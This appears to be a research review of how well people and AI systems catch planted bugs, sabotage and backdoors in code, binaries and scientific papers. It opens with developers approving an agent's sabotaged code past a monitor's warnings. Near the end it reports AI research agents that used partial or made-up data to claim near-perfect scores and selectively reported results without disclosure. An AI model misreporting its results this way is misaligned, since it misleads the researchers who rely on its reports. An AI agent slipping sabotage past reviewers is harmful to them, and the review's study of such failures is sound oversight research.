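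There is much less evidence of programmers recognising a flaw and approving it anyway. The nine developers who merged code after a correct warning may not have read or understood the warning. Six of them had barely reviewed the code, which leaves at most three who could have recognised the sabotage and gone ahead. In one session, a developer questioned a suspicious part of the code, then approved it after the agent's explanation convinced them it was harmless. This is closer to failing to recognise the sabotage than to choosing to ignore it.

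In the 2021 experiment, three reviewers said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but reported it only after the warning because they had not been confident that it was a problem. If the researchers had asked for even slight suspicions, the initial catch rate might have been a little higher, probably with more false alarms.

Few people clearly recognised the sabotage but ignored it, so making sure someone reads the flagged code may matter more than making warnings more alarming. Of the Northeastern participants, 9% preferred a monitor that only displays a warning, 70% wanted it to propose a fix and wait for approval, and 19% wanted it to remove the harmful code and tell them afterwards. The experiment tested only the warning, so it cannot show whether either alternative would stop more sabotage. A developer who approves changes without reading them might also approve the proposed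 fix without reading it, which would at least remove the malicious code if the monitor was right.

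## Do AI reviewers catch more flaws in code than people do?

AI models caught many more bugs than people did in the first large experiment to give both the same planted bugs, which OpenAI published in 2024. The experiment used short pieces of code, and the AI models also reported more bugs that did not exist. Later tests used whole code bases and compiled programs. In one, AI systems together found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities, and in another, the best model found 49% of the backdoors, but neither test included human reviewers.

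### The CriticGPT experiment

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. If the raters overlook a bug, they reward the model for writing it, so OpenAI wanted better reviewers. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read an AI model's critique. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code and trained a model from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, to write the critiques.

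OpenAI took programming answers written by ChatGPT, mostly in Python, and paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into each. The contractors described each bug as if they had just found it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to keep a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find.

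Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. The contractors could run the code and look things up in manuals, while the AI critics could only read the question and the answer. Raters read the description of the bug and scored whether each critique had pointed it out, without knowing who had written the critique.

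The researchers tested two AI critics, CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT told to write a critique. Both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows the three catch rates in a bar chart without printing the numbers. Raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

The rule for keeping bugs put the AI critics at a disadvantage, because contractors could keep a bug only if the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. A bug that the critic catches in 90% of attempts would be kept only 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), while one that it catches in 30% of attempts would be kept 97% of the time. The AI critics' lead is more convincing because the test contained more of the bugs they find difficult, and the contractors did not filter out bugs that people find easy.

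CriticGPT also had an advantage, since most of its training examples contained bugs that contractors had planted in the same way. The version that relied on this training alone could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made unprompted. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. But ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training in finding planted bugs, still caught more of them than the contractors did, so practice on similar bugs can't explain CriticGPT's whole lead.

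McAleese and colleagues estimated that a critic without the special training would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate is for CriticGPT without the search described below, and it comes from models of the GPT-4 generation.

### Why did people catch fewer bugs?

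After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues offer three explanations for the bugs people missed. The most important is that people made fewer comments. Some also lacked knowledge the task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The researchers add that some people could surely beat these models. Their contractors were typical of the experienced people OpenAI paid for this work, which is a lower standard than the best available programmer.

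People wrote shorter reviews than the AI critics, which complicates the comparison. A person who makes two comments may have had doubts about three other lines and not mentioned them, much as some peer reviewers stop listing errors once they have decided to reject a paper. The AI critics made more comments, but many were wrong or trivial, and both critics invented far more problems than people did. Part of the AI critics' lead therefore comes from a lower threshold for reporting a problem, and the experiment doesn't show how large the lead would be if both sides raised the same number of false alarms.

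CriticGPT's threshold for criticising code was adjustable. For each piece of code, it searched through 28 possible critiques and chose one using a quality score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus lowered the threshold and made critiques longer. In the main results, CriticGPT criticised four passages on average.

Asking for a written critique also uncovered bugs that a yes-or-no question missed. The researchers trained other models only to predict whether someone had tampered with the code, and small models struggled. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

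### People and AI critics together

McAleese and colleagues also had people review code starting from a critique written by CriticGPT, which they could edit. The resulting reviews were more comprehensive than those by people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer false or trivial claims than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those by people working alone.

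The contractors' changes to the critiques explain this result. They often deleted one of CriticGPT's comments or left it unchanged, and less often added one of their own. So they improved the reviews mostly by removing false alarms rather than by finding bugs that the AI had missed.

Raters preferred the review by a person working with CriticGPT to an unaided person's review in 60% of comparisons. They preferred CriticGPT's review to the unaided person's in 63%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding a person made the critiques more accurate, but there is no sign that raters liked them more. The comparisons used natural bugs that an earlier rater had already caught, so the result might not hold for planted bugs.

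CriticGPT also found problems in work that people had already approved. It reviewed a large sample of ChatGPT's training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Other contractors, who rated "flawless" answers without a critique, gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. These figures don't cleanly measure how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Some contractors may also have believed a false claim in a critique, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says sometimes happens.

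Critiques from an early model did not significantly help contractors judge harder code. The researchers showed contractors two solutions to a competition programming problem, one correct and one wrong, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. OpenAI had generated many solutions to get convincing pairs but only one critique for each solution, and the researchers suspect this imbalance explains why the critiques didn't help.

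### From short answers to whole code bases

CriticGPT reviewed answers that fit on a page or two, with no other files to consult. Programmers usually review changes to much larger programs, where a line can look correct and still break something elsewhere. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI later built for such changes, which can search the whole code base and run the code. In the paper's tests, these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

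OpenAI chose to let this reviewer miss some flaws so that it would raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers stop using a tool that bothers them too often, so a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it and the harm done by a false alarm. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

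That percentage is an imprecise measure of how often the comments are right, because code authors may ignore a correct comment, as some developers in the Northeastern experiment ignored correct warnings, or make a change that wasn't needed. It also isn't a catch rate, because it doesn't count the flaws the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues did test whether the reviewer could find known problems, but an earlier AI reviewer had found those problems and people had confirmed them, so the test left out any flaw the earlier reviewer had overlooked.

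### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test with planted flaws in whole code bases was a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The seven teams in the August 2025 final had each built a system that used AI models and conventional security tools to search for and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours and that each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models.

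The organisers planted the vulnerabilities in real open-source programs, the largest with 4.9 million lines of code. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, drawing on old vulnerabilities without copying them, so that a model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. About half of the flaws could be anywhere in a program. The rest were in a recent change, and the systems could see which lines had changed.

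DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43. DARPA first announced 70 planted vulnerabilities and later corrected the number. The repairs amount to 80% of the vulnerabilities found and 68% of those planted, though the corrected page still labels the 68% as a share of those identified.

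The 86% is the combined catch rate of all seven systems. Trail of Bits, the company that came second, says its system found 28 vulnerabilities, which would be at most 44% of those planted. The system also stopped working partway through the final. The contest therefore measured both how reliably a system could run for six days and how well it could find flaws.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams' systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024), which DARPA later reported as 37% and 25% of the total. AI models had improved by the final, but the teams also had another year to prepare and could run their systems on their own cloud computers instead of in a tightly restricted environment.

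### How much of the 86% was due to AI?

A system got credit for catching a flaw only if it produced an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, so lucky guesses and vague suspicions didn't count. This rule also let the organisers recognise real flaws that nobody had planted, which often have to be counted as false alarms in other tests. DARPA reported 18 such unplanted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

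Programmers have long found such inputs without AI by using fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted vulnerabilities to see how many it could find.

| | C programs | Java programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the ordinary fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
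| Found only by the teams | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The fuzzer found 54% of the flaws. It had easier conditions than the teams, since the researchers pointed it at the right parts of each program and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs detected it. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C vulnerabilities easy to find, because they wanted to test repairs.

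The teams found 22 of the 29 flaws (76%) that the fuzzer missed, which is better evidence of what AI adds. Zhang and colleagues credit the AI models for most of this improvement, because almost all the teams found some of these flaws, while only a few had added better conventional tools. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in recent changes, where the systems had information about which lines to check. This resembles ordinary code review and suggests that AI systems are particularly useful when someone has narrowed the search.

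The score sheet shows less about false alarms. The organisers cut a team's score by only 6% if half of its submissions were wrong, so a team could make many bad guesses and lose little. They also sent the teams 13 reports of suspected vulnerabilities, five of which were false. Two of the teams that asked an AI model to judge the reports got 10 and 9 of the 13 right. Thirteen reports are too few for a reliable false-positive rate.

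Repairs are harder to score than detections. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents the planted vulnerabilities along with inputs that triggered them, then checked the repairs by hand. Among the repairs that passed every automatic test, 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. Some prevented the crash without correcting its cause. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so newer agents may do better. But a benchmark that relies on automatic tests could still overstate how many flaws a system has repaired.

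### Backdoors in compiled programs

Many companies distribute software only as compiled programs, which consist of processor instructions. Compiling removes most of the names and structure that make source code readable. A reviewer can use a decompiler to turn the instructions back into something like source code, but the result is hard to follow.

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested whether AI agents could find backdoors in compiled programs. They planted backdoors in four open-source network programs and gave the agents the compiled versions, along with free decompilers and other analysis tools. In most tasks, the agent had to say whether a program had a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function containing it. In a few, it received three programs and had to say which ones had backdoors.

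In Grabowski and colleagues' first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Gemini 3 Pro found 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 37%. The researchers describe the backdoors as relatively obvious and think a skilled person could spot them fairly easily, but they did not test any people.

One of the successes took Claude Opus 4.5 five minutes. It searched the program's text for suspicious words and found none. It then listed the system functions that each part used and noticed that one part could run commands on the computer. It decompiled that part and saw that the commands came from whoever sent a request to the server.

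In another program, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function containing the backdoor and saw that it ran a command, but assumed this was a normal feature and moved on without checking where the command came from. A person who approves suspicious code because the author's explanation sounds plausible makes a similar mistake, though here the model supplied the explanation itself.

The agents were also unreliable on clean files, where models reported a backdoor or another problem that did not exist 28% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro described in detail how an attacker could use a setting in one program to run commands, but the source code showed that the program only read the setting as a number. Grabowski and colleagues say a practical malware detector should raise false alarms on fewer than 0.001% of clean files, because most software is safe.

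The benchmark's leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists some models that did much better on this measure. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms at its highest effort setting, but only 9% at its ordinary setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean files. The newest models listed date from early 2026.

Finding no false alarms is encouraging but weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks and many of them don't involve clean files. If a reviewer raises no false alarms on *n* clean files, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To show that a model meets the 0.001% target, testers would need about 300,000 clean files with no false alarms.

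### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The tests differ too much to show whether AI systems are better at finding vulnerabilities in source code (86%) than backdoors in compiled programs (49%). They also can't show whether AI systems do better at either task than programmers, who found 12% of planted flaws in one experiment when given no security instruction.

| Test | What the reviewers had | What counted as a catch | Result |
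|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT (2024) | A short piece of source code | A critique that described the bug | Both AI critics caught many more bugs than people |
| AI Cyber Challenge final (2025) | Programs of up to 4.9 million lines, with fuzzers and other tools | An input that triggered the flaw | 86%, pooled over seven teams |
| Compiled programs (2026) | Programs without source code, with decompilers | In most tasks, the address of the backdoor | 49% for the best single model |

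The results depend on what counts as a catch. A system that could describe a flaw but not trigger it would have scored a catch in the AI Cyber Challenge if the contest had accepted written descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 might have received credit for some backdoors it couldn't locate if the test of compiled programs had accepted a general suspicion.

Catch rates also depend on the tools available. Grabowski and colleagues left out programs written in the Go language because the free decompilers failed on them. Including those programs would have lowered the catch rate, but the drop would have reflected the decompilers more than the models. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a fuzzer could find more than half of the flaws, but it would have been little use on the short answers CriticGPT reviewed, many of which were not complete programs.

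The testers also chose how hard the flaws would be. OpenAI's contractors tried to keep bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, DARPA's organisers deliberately included some easy ones, and Grabowski and colleagues avoided sophisticated backdoors. A catch rate of 49% on one set of flaws could therefore reflect more skill than 86% on another. The CriticGPT experiment is the only one in which people and AI models reviewed the same flaws and had their reviews judged by the same rule, and it used models from 2024 and short pieces of code.

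## How many planted errors do AI reviewers find in papers?

In four benchmarks from 2026, the best AI reviewer found between 64% and 81% of the errors planted in scientific papers. The rate depends heavily on the model, its instructions and the kind of error. AI reviewers seem weakest at noticing that something is missing. None of these studies asked people to look for the same errors, so their results don't show whether AI reviewers do better than human ones.

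### Six benchmarks

The tests of medical reviewers used only a few altered papers. The newer benchmarks mostly use AI models both to write the errors and to judge the reviews, so they can include hundreds or thousands of errors.

For FLAWS, the earliest of the six, Xi and colleagues had two AI models alter papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, so that one of each paper's central claims no longer held. The models under test then listed the passages most likely to contain the error. With ten guesses, GPT-5 found the error 39.1% of the time, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found it 35.2% of the time, and the other three models scored between 20% and 23%.

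AAAI, another large AI conference, added an AI review to the human ones for all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and tests it on planted errors. GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. This system caught 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt asking for a review. GPT-5 also had the best score on FLAWS, 39.1%, so the much higher score here can't be explained by a newer model.

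Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Their best reviewer, GPT-5.5 working inside a program called OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. It comes from a University of Chicago lab, not from OpenAI, and Nguyen and colleagues also run it as a public website.

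Litvak tested general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools on his ten psychology papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems, including their own, on astrophysics and machine learning papers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested whether two older open-weight models detect when a paper contradicts itself or its figures.

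| Benchmark | Papers and errors | Who planted the errors | What counted as a catch | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 altered machine-learning papers, one error each | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | The error is in one of ten passages the model names | 39.1% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 errors in 120 AI papers, one per copy | GPT-5.4 | The review identifies the specific error and supports this with matching text | 63.9% |
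| Nguyen and colleagues | 3,365 errors in 74 papers (main results from 24 papers) | Gemini 3 Flash | A comment quotes the altered text and explains the error | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 100 errors in ten psychology papers | Litvak, working with Claude | An AI judge matches a comment to the error | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 errors in 30 papers, up to four per copy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three AI judges vote, with a further check in doubtful cases | 70.6% in astrophysics, 81.1% in machine learning |
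| Alharbi | 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers | Pixtral-Large, with checks that each error was detectable | The review gives the right location and the right problem | 22.2% for two models combined |

Litvak's result of 71% and Nguyen and colleagues' result of 71.6% are similar partly by coincidence. The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so he made harder ones. With another round of changes, the best score might have been 50% or 90%. The two studies do agree about Reviewer3, a commercial tool that caught 30% of the errors Litvak planted and 26.5% of those Nguyen and colleagues planted, and came last or close to last both times.

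### Are the planted errors real errors?

When an AI model plants errors, some of its changes do no harm. Biswas and colleagues had two people inspect 35 of their planted errors. Both considered 22 worth raising in a review and nine too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other four. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs and judged 33 to be valid errors.

The AAAI system had its lowest catch rates on errors in significance (44.8%) and presentation (56.7%). For each type, the inspectors both accepted only three of the seven errors they saw, so some of the system's misses may be changes that a sensible reviewer would ignore. The system caught 76.4% of errors in correctness, where the inspectors both accepted six of seven.

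Errors written by AI could also be unusually easy for AI to find. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the model planting the errors and the models looking for them may have learned similar patterns of what a mistake looks like. Their AI reviewers could then score well on the benchmark and still miss errors that an expert would consider important. Checking that each error is valid doesn't solve this, because a valid error can still be easy for AI models to find.

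### Which errors do AI reviewers catch?

Zubeldia and colleagues planted four types of error, each at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error was a small mismatch between the abstract and the main text, a clear one was two swapped digits, and a blatant one was a set of percentages adding up to more than 100. Citation errors ranged from a slightly misquoted value to a claim that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. "General" errors ranged from a typo to an abstract that contradicted the paper.

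Almost every system was better at catching more severe errors. The three strongest caught between 57% and 73% of subtle errors. Two small open-weight models designed for reviewing papers caught less than 5% of even the blatant errors. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, so learning to write like a human reviewer evidently did not teach it to find errors.

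The table gives the catch rates for four of the systems. The first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second is for machine learning. The long prompt was a 978-line set of reviewing instructions.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21% / 58% | 79% / 84% | 55% / 78% | 58% / 69% | 53% / 72% |
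| Claude Code, long prompt | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% | 61% / 73% |
| Skepthical | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% | 71% / 77% |

Each percentage for a single type rests on about 45 errors, so differences of ten points or so could easily be chance.

Nguyen and colleagues' best AI reviewer caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to equations, such as a reversed sign. It read the paper passage by passage, which hardly helped with the equations, since a single prompt caught 46%. One possible reason these results differ from Zubeldia's is that Nguyen and colleagues ran the models with reasoning mode off, so the models did not work through problems at length before answering.

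Results also varied by field: the same reviewer caught 92% of the errors in econometrics papers but 46% in papers on computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science. Those rates come from only three papers per field, but the weaker models also did worst on computational complexity in the full set of 74 papers.

### The model and its instructions

Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request to write a referee report. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 63.9% in machine learning, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and 43.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9% and 11.1%. The gap between the best and worst model was about 50 percentage points in both fields.

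This gap partly reflects differences in what each model includes in a referee report by default. With the long prompt, Gemini's catch rate rose to 37.3% in astrophysics and 51.1% in machine learning, so it could find many errors that it had not reported when simply asked for a review. Claude's rate rose by 17 points in astrophysics and 28 in machine learning. GPT-5.5's rose by 17 points in machine learning but by less than one in astrophysics.

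Other studies also found that reviewers catch more errors when told to look for them. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with 13 short papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws when asked for a general review but did better when asked to find errors. In Alharbi's study, an instruction to check the abstract against the results and the text against the figures raised the catch rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. Programmers similarly overlooked security problems when nobody mentioned security. A low catch rate in a general review is therefore weak evidence that a model or a person can't find the errors.

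### What do code and citation checks add?

Zubeldia and colleagues compared a single call to Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the same model and the same long prompt. Claude Code can also run programs and open files. In astrophysics papers, it caught 91% of the numerical errors and 71% of the mathematical errors, compared with 79% and 55% for the single call. In machine learning papers, which had fewer calculations to check, the tools made no significant difference.

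The agent had to be told to use its tools. With the one-sentence prompt, it read the astrophysics papers and replied without writing any scripts. It caught 28.8% of the errors, no more than the model had caught without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 longer scripts.

Skepthical, the AI reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to retrieve the cited paper and compare it with the claim. It caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could download papers from a public archive but never did, even with the long prompt.

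In machine learning, Skepthical lost its advantage, catching 53% of the citation errors while three systems that had not read the cited papers caught between 58% and 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already had good knowledge of that literature. By their count, general knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only four of the 45 in astrophysics. Reading the sources probably helps most in fields where a model has less knowledge of the literature.

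Skepthical's creators designed the test, so its results need some caution. The four types of error match Skepthical's four parts, which check citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues. Skepthical also combines models from three companies and makes more calls to them than a single-model reviewer does. But Zubeldia and colleagues fixed Skepthical's design before the test papers appeared, and they report results that don't favour it. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt did slightly better in machine learning, though the difference could be chance. With a shorter version of that prompt, GPT-5.5 came within two points of Skepthical in both fields.

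### Combining several reviewers

Different AI reviewers miss different errors. In Litvak's test, the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller gain from pooling. Six models run separately in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model.

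Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found that repeating the same model did not turn up more errors. Using different systems did in his test, but the systems often missed the same errors. If the eleven systems on his leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, seven of the 100 errors were missed by all eleven.

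Getting the 93% catch rate means reading all 3,641 comments that the eleven systems wrote on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, although many were presumably duplicates. GPT-5.5 alone wrote about 51 comments per paper to catch seven of the ten errors in each. Litvak did not check how many of the other 44 were right.

GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper. Refine.ink, one of the two commercial tools, cost about $50 per paper and caught 57 errors. It found more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did, but the two commercial tools together found only two errors that none of the general-purpose models caught.

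### Missing information

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. In one paper, he removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting data) and a sentence saying that the authors had reported all their measures, experimental conditions and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about this.

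A deletion is harder to notice than a false statement because it may leave no sentence that looks wrong. If a paper lists 100 trial participants in one section and 10 in another, a reviewer can compare the two numbers. To notice a missing disclosure, the reviewer has to know that such papers should contain one and check for it. Litvak links his result to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models did poorly at identifying what someone had removed from a document, even though they could see the original.

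The result is suggestive, but seven missed errors are a small sample, and Litvak does not say how many of the 100 planted errors were deletions. If half were, the chance that seven errors picked at random would all be deletions is below 1%. If 80% were, it is about 20%. If there were more than seven deletions, the systems must have caught some of them, so the evidence does not show that AI reviewers cannot detect missing information in general.

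The other benchmarks do little to settle the question, because most of them test errors that are present in the text. Nguyen and colleagues count a catch only if a comment quotes the altered text, and a pure deletion leaves nothing to quote. Some of their errors remove part of a statement, such as a condition that a theorem needs, but a reviewer can still quote the incorrect theorem. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately excluded questions such as whether a study lacks a control group. A reviewer could therefore score high on either benchmark and still be seriously weak at catching omissions.

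The AAAI test comes closer because its evaluation errors include a missing baseline (the existing method that a new one should be compared with) and a missing measure of performance. The system caught 75.5% of evaluation errors, one of its best results. Biswas and colleagues do not give separate figures for the missing items, so the system could have done well on the other evaluation errors and poorly on these. One of its stages also specifically directs the model to inspect baselines and measures, which makes the task much easier than having to think of what should be present.

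Alharbi planted contradictions, and the evidence against each false statement was still in the paper. But when the models received only a paper's text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given, despite an instruction to say that they could not assess figures. These models seem to have fabricated the missing material rather than detected its absence.

When the models received the figures, Qwen2.5-VL's catch rate fell from 11% to 6%, and Pixtral-Large's fell from 18% to 14%. For nine errors, only the figure contradicted the text, and neither model reliably caught any of these by checking the figure. Both models are much weaker than those in the other 2026 benchmarks, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models read figures.

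Asking AI reviewers to report everything that might be missing would probably catch more omissions, but every paper leaves something out. Users of the OpenAIReview website downvoted 283 comments. Nguyen and colleagues had an AI model sort these by likely reason, and it classed 43 as demands for detail that the paper could reasonably omit. A reviewer therefore needs to know which missing details matter, and the benchmarks hardly test this.

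### Can these results be compared with those for people?

None of the six studies reports how many of its planted errors human reviewers would find, though some compare AI reviewers with people in other ways. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with human reviews of 70 conference papers, but those papers contained no planted errors. Alharbi compared only the scores that people and models gave to papers. The models gave every group of papers an average of at least 7 out of 10, including those that human reviewers had given 3.4.

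BMJ reviewers found about three of the nine major errors in a paper, while GPT-5.5 found about seven of the ten errors in each of Litvak's papers. These results are hard to compare directly because some BMJ reviewers may have stopped early, and GPT-5.5 wrote far more comments than an editor would expect from a volunteer reviewer.

The errors also differed. The BMJ's researchers planted flaws in the design, analysis and reporting of clinical trials. Many of the newer errors are altered numbers, equations or citations, which a model can check against another part of the paper or against a source. People might find fewer of these than of the BMJ's errors, because checking every number is tedious. Models might do worse on the BMJ's errors than on the newer ones.

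A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same altered papers, instructions and comment limit. OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment came closest to this, but with code, and the AI reviewers clearly outperformed the human ones. A similar result for papers is therefore plausible, at least for errors that can be checked line by line.

People and AI reviewers may also be good at finding different things. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about a paper's novelty or overall approach. The AAAI organisers surveyed the people who ran the review process, and 47% of respondents agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, while 49% agreed that it had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught.

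## Can a reviewer tell that an experiment, its code or its data were altered?

A reviewer can sometimes tell, but rarely from the paper alone. In one 2025 study, an AI auditor that saw only the paper was about as accurate as chance at judging whether the research behind it was flawed. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the code and logs. In a 2026 benchmark, the best AI models found 46.7% of the real mismatches between papers and their code, and a later system found 80%. But if a result is false in the same way in every document, comparing them cannot expose it, and someone has to redo the calculation.

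The errors planted in papers were on the page, so a careful reader had a chance of finding them. If someone alters the experiment instead, the paper can contain no contradictions, because it correctly reports what the altered program produced.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, describe cases in which an experiment, its code or its data were altered without anyone planting a flaw. They tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about the results. The task was to sort sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a method tested honestly could not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively.

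In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% after using only part of the supplied data or making up its own, and it sometimes didn't disclose this in its papers. A reader who didn't know about the wrong labels would have seen an excellent result. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither in its papers, although its log for one run recorded that the aim was to speed up prototyping. Luo and colleagues think The AI Scientist's internal feedback favours quick ways of getting a high score.

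### What each kind of evidence can reveal

| The reviewer has | What this can reveal | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Contradictions, weak methods, implausible results | Anything the paper leaves out or describes wrongly |
| The code | Steps that differ from the paper's description | Whether this version of the code produced the results |
| The logs | Which experiments ran, including any the paper leaves out | False entries in the log |
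| The raw data | Impossible values, repeated rows, swapped columns | Wrong values that look plausible |
| The means to rerun the program | Reported results that the program does not produce | Faults in the program or data, which give the same wrong result again |

Luo and colleagues measured how much code and logs help an AI model detect faults in a research project. They asked the model whether a project had one of four faults: choosing benchmarks that were too easy, letting test data leak into training, using a misleading measure of success, or reporting only the experiments that did best on the test. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines catch rate and precision into one number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

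The researchers tested for selective reporting by giving each system's selection mechanism five candidate experiments and recording which one it would report. When they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials. It never chose the worst candidate when the test scores agreed with the other results. The chosen candidate's high test score may be largely due to luck. The resulting paper could describe the chosen experiment accurately, so a reviewer would need the log to learn about the other four.

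The model got about one judgment in four wrong, even though it had all the files and its instructions named the fault to look for and explained how to recognise it. A reviewer without those instructions would probably do worse, as programmers did when nobody mentioned security.

### Where the paper and the code disagree

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) contains 635 mismatches between scientific papers and their code. Of these, 92 were real mismatches that people had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, or in papers that tried to reproduce earlier research. GPT-5 created the other 543 by changing a few lines of research code. In one of the real cases, the paper described training an image classifier on a mixture of original and generated images, but the code used only the generated ones.

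The researchers gave each paper and its code to 22 models and asked them to list mismatches between the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini found the most real mismatches, 43 of the 92 (46.7%). GPT-5 found 41% of the real mismatches and 70% of the synthetic ones, though it had written the synthetic ones itself. GPT-5 Mini's lead over the larger GPT-5 may be partly due to its longer lists, which averaged 5.3 mismatches per paper, compared with 4.6 for GPT-5.

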